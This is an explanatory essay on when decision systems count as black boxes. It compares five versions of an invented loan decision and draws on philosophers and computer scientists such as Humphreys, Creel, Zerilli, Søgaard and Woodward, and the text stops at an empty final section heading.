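# Complex or opaque: when a decision system with listable factors is a black box

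## What "black box" means, and five versions of one loan decision

A system is a black box to someone who knows its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. The phrase goes back to radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Cyberneticists, who study control and feedback in machines and animals, adopted the phrase in the 1950s. People now often use it to complain about computer systems that help decide who gets a loan, a benefit or parole.

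People make that complaint about different kinds of systems. Some are hard to follow only because they use many factors, or complicated ones, which a patient person could list in full. Others seem to have no reasons that anyone could state. The main question here is whether the first kind should be called black boxes. A second is whether an investigator who discovers what influenced a decision has explained it, even if the decider does not admit that influence.

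### One name for several troubles

Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, gave the idea a mathematical form. He treated every kind of stimulus and response as a channel between the box and its environment, and he allowed responses that are not proportional to the input. He worked through boxes that transmit their input perfectly, damp it or amplify it, and he held that the scheme would fit physical, biological and social systems alike. He also called the theory superficial because it ignores the box's structure. Applied to a bank, such a theory would relate applications to answers and might predict the next answer very well. But it could not establish how the bank arrives at the answer, since many different mechanisms can produce the same inputs and outputs.

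Bunge's scheme also fits systems that anyone could look into. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of modelling a city as a source of pollution. The modeller could examine each chimney but chooses not to, because the total fuel entering the city is enough to estimate its carbon dioxide emissions. A refused borrower does not have that choice, which is why the definition above includes not knowing.

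It also refers to "a person" because knowledge belongs to somebody. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that one system can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a layperson. But they also think a deep neural network is more opaque than a hand-coded set of rules, whoever is looking.

Jenna Burrell's much-cited 2016 list gives three sources of opacity, which the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Under secrecy, a firm or a government withholds the workings. Under technical illiteracy, the workings may be public, but in code that the person cannot read. Scale and complexity can be an obstacle even for people with access and training. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of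 Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), someone competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights to examine. A disclosure law or a whistle-blower can deal with secrecy, and a programming course or a trusted expert can deal with missing skill, but none of these reduces the number of connections and weights.

People also use "black box" as an accusation. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) separates the diagnosis that nobody knows how a system works from the political charge that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. The charge can be fair even when the diagnosis is false, for instance when a company understands its product but does not disclose how it works.

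In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin counts two kinds of function as black boxes, those too complicated for any human to comprehend and those that are proprietary. Some models are both. If a model is complicated but not proprietary, people at least know which variables it uses and what form it has, and they can try to analyse its parts. If it is proprietary but simple, they may not even be able to run test cases on it. Rudin adds that companies that keep their models secret have a reason to make them complicated, since competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple product.

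Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company published it, so she classes it as "proprietary" rather than "complicated". Yet in the same paper she uses COMPAS to illustrate the dangers of "overly complicated" models. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, she argues, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error. These two judgements don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can understand a form and still make mistakes filling it in, but they require a very broad sense of "complicated".

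Mann and colleagues, who extend the list of sources to eight, distinguish complexity that comes from the number of parts from complexity that comes from their interaction. They separately treat "foreign representation", where a system encodes information in a form foreign to people or responds to patterns that mean nothing to them. Written rulebooks can have both kinds of complexity without foreign representation. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed human cognitive limits even when people wrote every one of them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), however, ties what it calls standard or "black box" opacity to machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data. Writers thus disagree about whether length alone can make a system opaque.

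### Factors, reasons and faithful explanations

A *factor* is anything that can change the decision when it changes, whether a single entry on a form or a quantity computed from hundreds of entries. Factors are *listable* when someone can write them all down and say how each one counts, however long the list is. *Complex* and *complicated* both mean that the factors are many or take many steps to compute. A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot state its reasons even with full access to it, which is a narrower sense than Burrell or Mann and colleagues use. COMPAS is a black box to a defendant, but it need not be opaque to him if Rudin has read the documentation correctly.

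"Reason" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) introduces them with Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and superstitiously believes that this is a way to destroy them. His hatred and belief are *explanatory* reasons because they make sense of what he does, but they are not *justifying* reasons because they don't count in favour of it. The encyclopedia's later entry, *Reasons for Action* (2016), starts from a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A scorecard has no motives, so when people ask for "the reason" behind a score, they want either what produced it or what would justify refusing someone on that basis. A bank can explain what produced the score and still need to justify the refusal.

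An explanation is *faithful* when it names what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a program with a second component, trained on justifications people wrote, that writes a justification for each output. These justifications will tend to sound right but may not match the computation. They suggest the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending and believes it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions.

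An explanation can match every output of a model and still be unfaithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history without explicitly using race. Because both inputs correlate with race in her datasets, a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit the outputs but misdescribe the computation. Rudin also argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model. Her argument applies to explanations of the whole model, so an explanation of one decision can still be faithful in the sense used here without describing the rest of the model.

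### A loan, decided five ways

The bank, the applicant and all the figures are invented. In the first version, the bank uses a short scorecard. Each applicant starts with 50 points, gains 2 for each year in their current job, and loses 15 for each missed payment and 1 for each percentage point of their debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debts). The bank refuses anyone whose total is below 0. The applicant has been in her job for 4 years and has a debt ratio of 35. The table shows her total with her actual record of two missed payments, and what it would be with one.

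| | Two missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 50 | 50 |
| Years in the job (4 × 2) | +8 | +8 |
| Missed payments (15 each) | −30 | −15 |
| Debt ratio | −35 | −35 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **8** |
| Bank's answer | refuse | accept |

Anyone who holds this card can list its three factors and how each one counts. The applicant can also work out *counterfactuals*, statements of what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Here, one fewer missed payment would have changed it, as would a debt ratio of 28 or four more years in the job. (Rudin points out that when several such statements are true, the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant to make.) The card does not show why a missed payment takes off 15 points rather than 10, or whether it is fair to count missed payments at all. Even full access to the arithmetic does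 not answer these questions, which are about justifying reasons.

In the second version, the bank replaces the debt ratio with one complicated factor, computed from 24 months of bank entries by a written rule of twelve steps. One step might remove transfers between the applicant's own accounts, and another might give recent months more weight. Suppose the rule yields 35 for her, so her total is still −7. The list still has three lines, and the bank can attach the twelve steps. With the rule, her statements and some patience, she could check the number by hand. But she may have no short name for what it measures, and no quick way to tell which entries raised it. To find out whether one large cash withdrawal mattered, she would have to delete that entry and run the twelve steps again.

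The third version is a card with 5,000 small factors, none of which can move the total by more than a tenth of a point. Each is still a factor, because it could tip an applicant who stands just below the line. For an applicant at −7, no single change would help, and at least 70 factors would have to change together. The bank can print the whole list, which runs to 100 pages at 50 lines a page, and the applicant can check any line. It is less clear whether she can then say why the bank refused her. A long model does not always have this effect. Rudin describes a lending rule with hundreds of grounds for refusal, each sufficient by itself, where the bank need only show a client one that applied to her. The 5,000-line card contains no such ground, because the refusal comes from the sum.

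In the fourth version, a neural network makes the decision. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the bank's records of past loans. The bank, or the firm that supplied the network, can write down every input, weight and operation. But it is harder to say how each input counts, because the effect of a missed payment now depends on the other inputs. The numbers passed between layers also have no labels. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) warns that features a machine constructs may have no clear meaning even for specialists in the field. The engineers may therefore be no more able than the applicant to tell what any of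 these numbers stands for just by reading them.

Another unknown is why the network's weights have the values they have. Doboszewski and Elder report a distinction between this question and the question of why a network gives a certain output for a certain input. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the learning process as a separate source of opacity, and attributes part of that opacity to feedback, dependence on context and sensitivity to starting conditions. By contrast, an employee picked the number 15 on the short card and could perhaps say why.

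The fifth version is the short card plus an undisclosed 10-point penalty for some postcodes. If the applicant with one missed payment lives in one of those postcodes, the published card gives her 8, but her real total is −2 and the bank refuses her. Whoever maintains the card could write out the complete list of factors in a minute. The applicant doesn't know about the penalty, and the loan officer who speaks to her may not know either if it is in software that the bank bought. The postcode is an *unadmitted factor*, meaning that it affects the decision but is missing from the decider's own account, through concealment or ignorance.

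An outsider could still find the postcode penalty by comparing applicants who differ only in where they live. If the bank reveals only its yes or no, the comparison has to use people whose published total lies between 0 and just under 10, because the penalty changes nobody else's answer. An investigator who noticed only that refusals cluster in poor districts would have a pattern consistent with the penalty, but would not yet have identified the line on the card. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, since her total would have been 13 even after the penalty. But she would also have got the loan at another address, despite the missed payment. Philosophers disagree about whether the postcode, once somebody has found it, is a reason for the refusal or only a cause of it.

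## Arguments over whether a list too long to grasp is opaque

All sides agree that the bank could print its 5,000-line card, but they disagree about whether an applicant with the printout and time to read it might still not know why the bank refused her. Philosophers of science have had the same argument over computer simulations, which can run through more steps than any scientist could check.

### Impossible in principle or only in practice

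The most cited definition comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on what the person can claim to know. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

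On the weaker definition, even the short scorecard is opaque to an applicant until the bank shows it to her, simply because she does not know what it contains. Once she has the 5,000 lines in front of her, only essential opacity could apply, and whether it does depends on what "impossible" means. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif takes a process to be essentially opaque to people if they have no realistic way around the limit on how much information they can process. The definition does not require that no possible mind could follow the process, and Humphreys even considered forms of science that artificial intelligence could follow and people could not.

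Humphreys's wording supports both sides. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes him describing processes so fast and complex that nobody can "in practice" reproduce or understand them. But in earlier work he imagined slowing a computation down until a person could, in principle, examine each step, and said it would then become transparent. Creel answers that the obstacle is length, not speed. Anyone can read a program's code and logs after it has finished, but checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime.

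If checking one line of the bank's card takes ten seconds, the applicant, working eight hours a day, would need less than two days to check 5,000 lines, nearly 350 days to check a million, and more than 900 years to check a billion. If "cannot" means "cannot in principle", none of these cards is opaque. If it means "cannot in practice", the billion-line card is opaque and the 5,000-line card probably isn't, but there is no particular number of lines at which a card becomes opaque.

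That may be acceptable if opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart (2021) starts from the rough idea that the workings of an opaque simulation are difficult to access. According to Greif, Beisbart makes opacity depend on how hard it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber treats Humphreys's opacity as a practical trade-off between the quality of the output and the time it takes to inspect the steps. On this view, two days of checking might be worthwhile for a mortgage but not for a phone contract.

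Yet the applicant who spends those two days verifying every line may still be dissatisfied, because all she can say about the refusal is that the lines add up to −7. This is Creel's second objection to Humphreys: even after checking each step by hand, we might not understand how the steps together produce the result, or how much each one contributed. The card at least shows the size of each contribution. Whether the applicant now knows everything "epistemically relevant" depends on whether that phrase includes some overall view of the sum, which the definition leaves open.

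### Following a calculation and understanding its parts

According to Creel, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes two properties that this question combines. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The bank's twelve-step rule might be simulatable in an evening but not decomposable, if nobody can explain intuitively what step seven is for. The 5,000-line card could be decomposable but not simulatable, since each line might be as plain as "paid a garage bill in March: minus 0.02" while working through them all takes two days.

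Creel objects that working through one calculation does not make a whole model transparent, because even a hopelessly complicated program may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately ends in an error message. This objection matters more to a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats everybody than to the applicant, who is asking only about her own case.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli arranges related ideas on a scale. A system is *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once, as with a simple linear formula. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it piece by piece, even if the whole is too much to hold in mind. It is merely *tractable* if all its operations are well-defined computations, which is true of every technical system. The table applies these terms and Lipton's to four of the five loan systems. It omits the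 secret postcode penalty because access would remove its opacity.

| Loan system | Can someone work through it in reasonable time? | Does each part have a plain meaning? | Zerilli's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short card | Yes | Yes | Fathomable |
| Card with the twelve-step factor | Yes, with patience | Not every step | Hard to place |
| Card with 5,000 factors | In about two days | Yes, if every line does | Intelligible |
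| Neural network | No | No | Tractable only |

Zerilli draws the line between intelligible and opaque models at linearity. In a linear model, each factor adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other factors are. He argues that such a model is hard to follow only because of limits on working memory and attention. A neural network is opaque in a different way because its inputs interact, so nobody can say what one of them contributes by itself. He calls this opacity "in principle", but his reason is that disentangling the interactions is "practically impossible", which sounds like the same human limit. He also counts random forests as intelligible. These combine the outputs of many decision trees and are not linear, so linearity cannot be his only criterion.

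Still, the 5,000-line card can be summarized exactly because its lines add up. The bank can group them under headings and print subtotals, for example +21.4 for employment, −18.9 for spending, −14.2 for past payments and +4.7 for everything else, which sum to −7. The applicant loses detail but learns which categories counted against her. A network's inputs interact, so simple addition would not produce such a summary.

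The subtotals help only if the 5,000 lines can be sorted under meaningful headings. If they can't, the bank can only hand over the list. Zerilli recalls a similar worry from the neuroscientist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 about problems solved by many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". A linear card can also be its own simplest description. Such a card would still be intelligible in Zerilli's sense, but the applicant could give no reason shorter than the card itself.

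### Adding one property at a time

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has tried to settle which properties of neural networks make them opaque, and he distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, by Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl, takes up this second definition.

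To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, because other properties might keep the network opaque.

One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions that outputs "1" for red cylinders and blue boxes and "0" for blue cylinders and red boxes. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each feature is in each class from counts in past examples. To classify a film review, it starts with the overall odds that a review is positive and multiplies them once for every word. A word that is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones triples the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the classifier is in effect a scorecard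 with a line for each word.

Søgaard argues that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. He expects many of his colleagues to object that a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters is still transparent, because one can go through its independent parameters one by one and pick out those that matter. He replies that sometimes no small set of parameters matters. Suppose a 50-word positive review contains four positive words and two negative ones. If each positive word triples the odds and each negative word divides them by three, even odds become 9 to 1, and we can say that the four positive words outweighed the two negative ones. But a 100-word review might contain eight positive words and four negative ones, and as reviews grow, the list soon becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. A tree with thousands of nested questions would also be too large to grasp. Size isn't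 sufficient for training-opacity, however, since each number in even a huge Naive Bayes model comes from a count that someone could repeat.

Using continuous quantities rather than discrete symbols does not by itself make a system hard to understand, though some writers blame it for the opacity of neural networks. People understand small Naive Bayes models, which use probabilities, and probabilities are continuous. A rule that depends on whether someone is above a certain height and age is also easy to understand.

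**Nonlinearity.** The tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear and easy to follow. So are many tax systems, which apply a different rate above a threshold, and the most common nonlinear function in networks works in much the same way. Søgaard also chains two such rules. The first turns *x* into 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A starting value of 10 therefore stays 10, 20 becomes 83, and 40 becomes 499. Longer chains with more inputs would be harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes this to their size.

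A neural network's inner units each combine many inputs, unlike the entries on a form, and critics say this makes the units meaningless. Søgaard answers that science combines variables all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density, yet a small decision tree that uses mass is no harder to follow because mass combines other variables.

Networks learn from one batch of examples after another, and the order of the batches can affect the result. Søgaard thinks this makes even a network with two weights training-opaque, unless the training method guarantees the same result in any order. This order-dependence has no bearing on inference-opacity, because two networks with identical weights are equally easy or hard to understand, even if one was trained and the other got its weights by a lucky random draw.

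The argument about size is weaker than the other four. In Søgaard's example, positive words outnumber negative ones by two to one at every length. A reader can grasp that ratio as easily for a review of 10,000 words as for one of 50, although the list of individual words becomes useless. The ratio leaves things out, and it would mislead if a few negative words carried unusually heavy weights. Søgaard recognises this as a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness, much as a half-page summary of a novel must leave out more than a full-page one. But a huge model need not be opaque to someone if a short summary is faithful enough for them. Size makes a model opaque only when no such summary exists or nobody can find it.

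### What to count

The compound-variable argument applies to the bank's second card, which has three lines, one of them computed in twelve steps. Mass shows that a factor doesn't become mysterious just because it combines others, but it is an easy example, with only two ingredients, a familiar name, and uses that people learn at school. The bank's factor might combine 1,440 account entries (60 a month for 24 months) and have no name. Søgaard would say that any remaining difficulty again comes from size, this time within one line.

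Any neural network could be written as a card with one line: "Take the network's output and refuse if it is below 0." The card would have a single factor and explain almost nothing. A useful measure of a list's size therefore has to count what goes into each factor as well as the number of factors.

But counting every ingredient can overstate how opaque a factor is. The average of 1,440 account entries uses as many numbers as the twelve-step factor does, yet few people would call an average opaque. Its rule is simple, and raising any entry predictably raises the average a little. The twelve-step factor is harder to understand because its steps treat entries differently. A single complicated factor can therefore be as clear as a simple one or as obscure as a long list.

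Søgaard uses the size thesis against Zerilli. His example combines a small Naive Bayes model, which is fathomable by Zerilli's standard, with a rule that reports "confident" when the model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combined system is no longer linear, so it should count as unintelligible, but anyone can follow it. (The bank's short card has a similar threshold, since its yes-or-no answer changes at a total of 0.) Søgaard adds that networks can generally be rewritten as decision trees. If networks are always unintelligible, then trees should be too, and he thinks only size explains why we find some trees easy.

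This shows that linearity is not a strict boundary, but Zerilli's point about interaction still holds in another form. A linear card with 20 yes-or-no entries needs 20 weights, while a card that could give every combination of answers its own score would need 1,048,576 lines. Interaction between two inputs is harmless, as the coloured shapes show, but interaction among many inputs can require an enormous card even for a short form. It can also prevent the exact subtotals that make a long linear card manageable.

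### Can a small system be opaque?

Søgaard ends by conjecturing that no small model is inference-opaque. He presents this as an empirical hypothesis, since he has found no counterexample in the literature, and admits he cannot prove that size is the only cause of inference-opacity.

Secrecy doesn't make a model a counterexample to the conjecture, which concerns experts who can inspect the model. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a proprietary tool for assessing offenders that is a black box to people outside the company, though it may be simple enough to grasp. Nobody has shown that experts who could inspect it would fail to understand it.

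The logistic map, a formula that Stein and Raidl discuss, provides a better test. Biologists use it to model how one generation's population affects the next. Each round replaces *x*, a number between 0 and 1, with 4*x*(1 − *x*). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. A fourth kind of short card could tell the bank to enter the applicant's debt ratio as *x*, run ten rounds, and refuse anyone whose result is above 0.6. The bank would then accept an applicant with a debt ratio of 51% and refuse one with 52%.

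Anyone with a calculator can work through this card in a few minutes, so it is simulatable. Its only input and its one operation are clear. Yet the applicant cannot explain why 52% is bad and 51% is good, except by repeating the calculation. No statement such as "higher debt counts against you" is true of the card. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes the general point that we can be unable to work out the consequences of even simple models.

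Søgaard can reply that the short rule produces a long table. Written out, the card divides debt ratios from 0 to 100% into 1,025 bands that alternate between acceptance and refusal. If size means the length of that table, the card is large and the conjecture stands. But he usually uses size to mean the number of parameters, and by that measure the card is tiny and the conjecture fails, at least as a claim about every possible rule. It could still be true of the models that people actually train on data, which are the ones he surveyed.

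Creel mentions a more radical limit. For some computations, nobody can predict the output without running them to the end. For others, no prediction is possible, as the halting problem suggests. No general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. So a reader with full access to a short program's text may still be unable to foresee what it will do. It is less clear whether this leaves a decision unexplained afterwards, because the bank could still show the applicant the ten rounds that led to her refusal. That account would be faithful to what produced the refusal, but it would contain no consideration she could recognise as bearing on a loan.

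### "Fundamentally understandable" systems and white boxes

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system has to be inscrutable. He calls algorithms "fundamentally understandable" and thinks critics who treat them otherwise make a category error. People build a system for a purpose and decide it is good enough to use, so investigators can ask what it was meant to do, which alternatives its makers rejected and how they tested it. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. When outsiders cannot get this information, Kroll blames the power of those who control the system.

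In his lending example, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes, and so score people by their clothes. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could exploit the rule by dressing up. A competent lender should discover this during testing and reject the model, without needing to trace every calculation.

Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, and that there are mathematical limits to analysing software. He answers that using such a system is a choice, and that the choice is malpractice if the system is inadequate for its purpose. We may then know whom to blame, but the system is still opaque. A bank's records may show why it bought a learned system and how well the system predicts defaults, but they won't help a refused applicant learn what in her application counted against her.

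A similar claim in debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is that neural networks are "white boxes" because researchers can read every weight. Zerilli quotes David Leslie making nearly the same point. Leslie calls a model a "mathematical glass box" in the restricted sense that it consists entirely of computable operations, and he distinguishes this formal transparency from a semantic explanation of what the parts do in producing the output. Access to the weights is valuable because an engineer can trace a result, change an input and rerun the network exactly, which nobody can do with a loan officer's brain. But Zerilli calls this tractability, and all technical systems have it, so it cannot show that a particular system is easy to understand.

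Creel's own analysis helps to show why these writers seem to contradict one another. She distinguishes three things one might know about a system, and argues that a person can have any of them without the others:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules.
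- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware.

An applicant who has read the short card knows its rule. She may not know facts about the code, such as that the bank's software treats a blank entry as a missed payment, or facts about the run, such as that a clerk typed "2" instead of "1" on the day she applied. Scientists can miss both kinds of fact too. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed. Balloon-borne telescopes need special hardware because cosmic rays can flip bits in their data, which no one could detect by reading the algorithm.

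With a neural network the gap is usually in the other direction. Someone with the weights and inputs can trace every unit's response, which in a small network gives a kind of structural knowledge. But Creel says we still wouldn't know how the learned "algorithm" brings about the result, so we would lack functional transparency. The people who say "white box" and those who say "black box" are therefore each partly right, since we can trace the network's computation without knowing the rule it has learned. Kroll's appeal to a system's purpose and testing doesn't fit any of the three levels, since it concerns why people built and adopted the system. *Transparency as design publicity* likewise observes that the debate about inscrutability mostly depends on what people mean by "explaining the model".

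People can still disagree after separating the levels, because they can set the standard for each one high or low. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* applies Creel's terms to cosmology and holds that functional transparency requires only knowing which algorithm a program uses, such as an artificial neural network. By that standard, the applicant has functional transparency if the bank tells her it uses a neural network. Creel's own standard is stricter, because she says of programs that evolve by trial and error that we may know the class of algorithm without knowing the algorithm itself.

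### What the factors stand for, and whether they matter

Suppose engineers found a short rule inside the bank's network: refuse when quantity *q* exceeds 3. They know how to compute *q* and how it affects the decision, but not what it measures. It might track insecure work, seasonal spending or some habit nobody has named. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing what a network represents from not knowing how learning shaped it. In Greif's summary, a model is *what-opaque* (he writes "w-opaque") when an observer has no insight into what it represents, and Boge thinks this is characteristic of machine learning.

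Such cases don't persuade Søgaard, because standard clustering methods also create categories that have no existing name, and people count those methods as transparent. He is right that an expert can use *q* to say why the rule gives its output, but "your *q* was 3.4" gives the applicant nothing to assess or dispute. Counting parameters can't settle whether stating a reason requires saying what the factor is about in the world. If it does, a three-line card with one unnamed learned factor could be opaque, and the conjecture about small models would fail again. If a formula is enough, the card is transparent.

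Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks when a model helps us understand something in the world. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what we want to understand, and that not knowing how the model works is often harmless. For example, a climate scientist whose program multiplies a series of numbers doesn't need to know which of several equivalent procedures it uses.

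Her main example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. It places two kinds of counters on a board and moves any counter when fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model is completely transparent, and simple enough that Schelling worked it out with coins on a checkerboard. But it shows only that mild preferences could segregate a city. Nobody could use it to explain why any real city was segregated until researchers gathered evidence about people's actual preferences and moves.

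Sullivan compares this with Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested on 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. One of its developers said the team could build such models without knowing how the models work. Sullivan thinks the network still shows how it is possible for a single model to predict many diseases from past records. It does not explain why a particular patient fell ill, and she thinks this is mainly because evidence is missing on whether the patterns it uses are causes or only proxies.

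This doesn't conflict with the claim that Deep Patient is a black box. Sullivan says that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding the model, and that understanding the model is a different goal from understanding disease. A refused borrower usually wants to understand the model, meaning what the bank's system did with her application. Sullivan's argument matters when the borrower asks whether the bank was right to count missed payments. The short card can supply the explanatory reason, but a justifying reason needs evidence that people who miss payments are less likely to repay. If that link is poor, the system can refuse people without a defensible reason, even when everybody understands how it works.

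### Full access to how a system learned

Stein and Raidl also argue that access alone is not enough for understanding, but they focus on the training process. Researchers can have the code, the data and every setting. Stein and Raidl say the learning algorithm is then a fully accurate representation of how the weights change, because it is the process that changes them. No scientist studying the weather or an animal population has anything comparable. Yet the people who design networks often cannot predict what training will do.

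Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns the random numbers from which training begins. In one experiment they cite, a network learned when researchers drew its starting weights from one bell-shaped distribution, but failed to learn at all when they changed a single parameter of that distribution. In another, the choice between two similar ways of drawing the weights changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. For comparison, Stein and Raidl note that the winning error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017. They grant that one could dispute whether a change in the distribution counts as small.

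They also describe a feedback loop. At each step, training subtracts from a weight a small multiple of the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would change if that weight changed. The slope also depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. So a researcher can compute any single update exactly and still be unable to give a simple explanation in which one weight moved first and caused the rest to move.

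Stein and Raidl take their standard of understanding from work on simulations. Researchers have *pragmatic* understanding of a set-up if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use that knowledge to control the outcome. By this standard, people understand the short scorecard, since they can see at once that another missed payment makes refusal more likely, but they do not understand much of network training, where choosing the starting weights is often guesswork.

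Søgaard instead attributes much of the trouble to the fact that nobody keeps the order in which the network saw its examples. He suggests that what happened in training is inaccessible only without that history. The researchers Stein and Raidl describe have the history, or could make one by running the procedure again, but they can't use it to predict what will happen next time. A complete record lets them trace what happened to a particular weight, but may not help them explain why this kind of training works.

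Neither answer determines whether the finished loan system is opaque. Søgaard describes two identical networks, only one of which was trained. If someone could state the reasons for the trained network's decisions, the same reasons would hold for the untrained one. The training history becomes relevant when the applicant asks why the network counts missed payments so heavily. No employee chose that weighting, unlike the 15 points on the short card. The bank can replay every update that produced it and still be unable to justify it.

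## Arguments over whether a named factor is a reason

Søgaard also asks how opaque a neural network is compared with a person, using the example of a doctor called Mary. Mary has seen many patients with sleep apnea, a disorder that disrupts breathing during sleep, and by coincidence all of them had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, also has bushy eyebrows and reports shallow, infrequent breathing at night. Mary diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric noticed her constantly looking at his eyebrows, so he suspects that they influenced her and complains to the National Board of Health. Mary may be unable to confirm or deny it. She may not know, and she may no longer remember the faces of the patients who gave her the association.

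Søgaard thinks this makes Mary harder to inspect than a network, because someone could at least print out the network's calculations. Even if the Board established that the eyebrows were the deciding factor in the diagnosis, philosophers would still disagree about whether it had found Mary's reason.

### Changing the eyebrows

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, a factor causes an outcome if someone could change the outcome by intervening on that factor alone. Explaining the outcome means showing how it would have differed if the factor had been different. The Board would therefore ask what Mary would have said if Eric had plucked his eyebrows before the appointment. If she would have sent him home, the eyebrows help to explain the diagnosis. The test doesn't depend on what Mary believes about herself, so a factor she doesn't admit can explain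 her decision as well as one she announces.

Eric's diagnosis alone can't show what kind of doctor Mary is. The table compares three doctors she might be.

| Patient | Goes by symptoms only | Needs symptoms and eyebrows | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, bushy eyebrows (Eric) | apnea | apnea | apnea |
| Symptoms, thin eyebrows | apnea | no apnea | apnea |
| No symptoms, bushy eyebrows | no apnea | no apnea | apnea |
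| No symptoms, thin eyebrows | no apnea | no apnea | no apnea |

If Mary requires both the symptoms and bushy eyebrows, plucking Eric's eyebrows would have changed his diagnosis. If she accepts either, plucking them would have changed nothing, because his symptoms were enough. She is still clearly biased, and will misdiagnose healthy people with bushy eyebrows. Woodward's fuller account handles such cases by letting the investigator alter other factors too. Without the symptoms, Eric's diagnosis would have depended on his eyebrows, so on this account they were among its causes, even though he would have received the same diagnosis without them. The Board could therefore prove that Mary is biased without proving that her bias changed Eric's diagnosis.

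The intervention test can also pick out too many factors. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) describe the legal scholar Winnie Taylor's hypothetical case of a lender that adds up points for eight factors, such as whether the applicant rents and whether he has a home phone. An applicant who falls one point short could be given all eight as principal reasons for the refusal, since a gain on any of them would have got him the loan. All eight statements are true, and choosing only one to tell him would be arbitrary. For the applicant at −7, by contrast, no single line of the bank's 5,000-line card passes the test.

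### What Mary saw in the diagnosis

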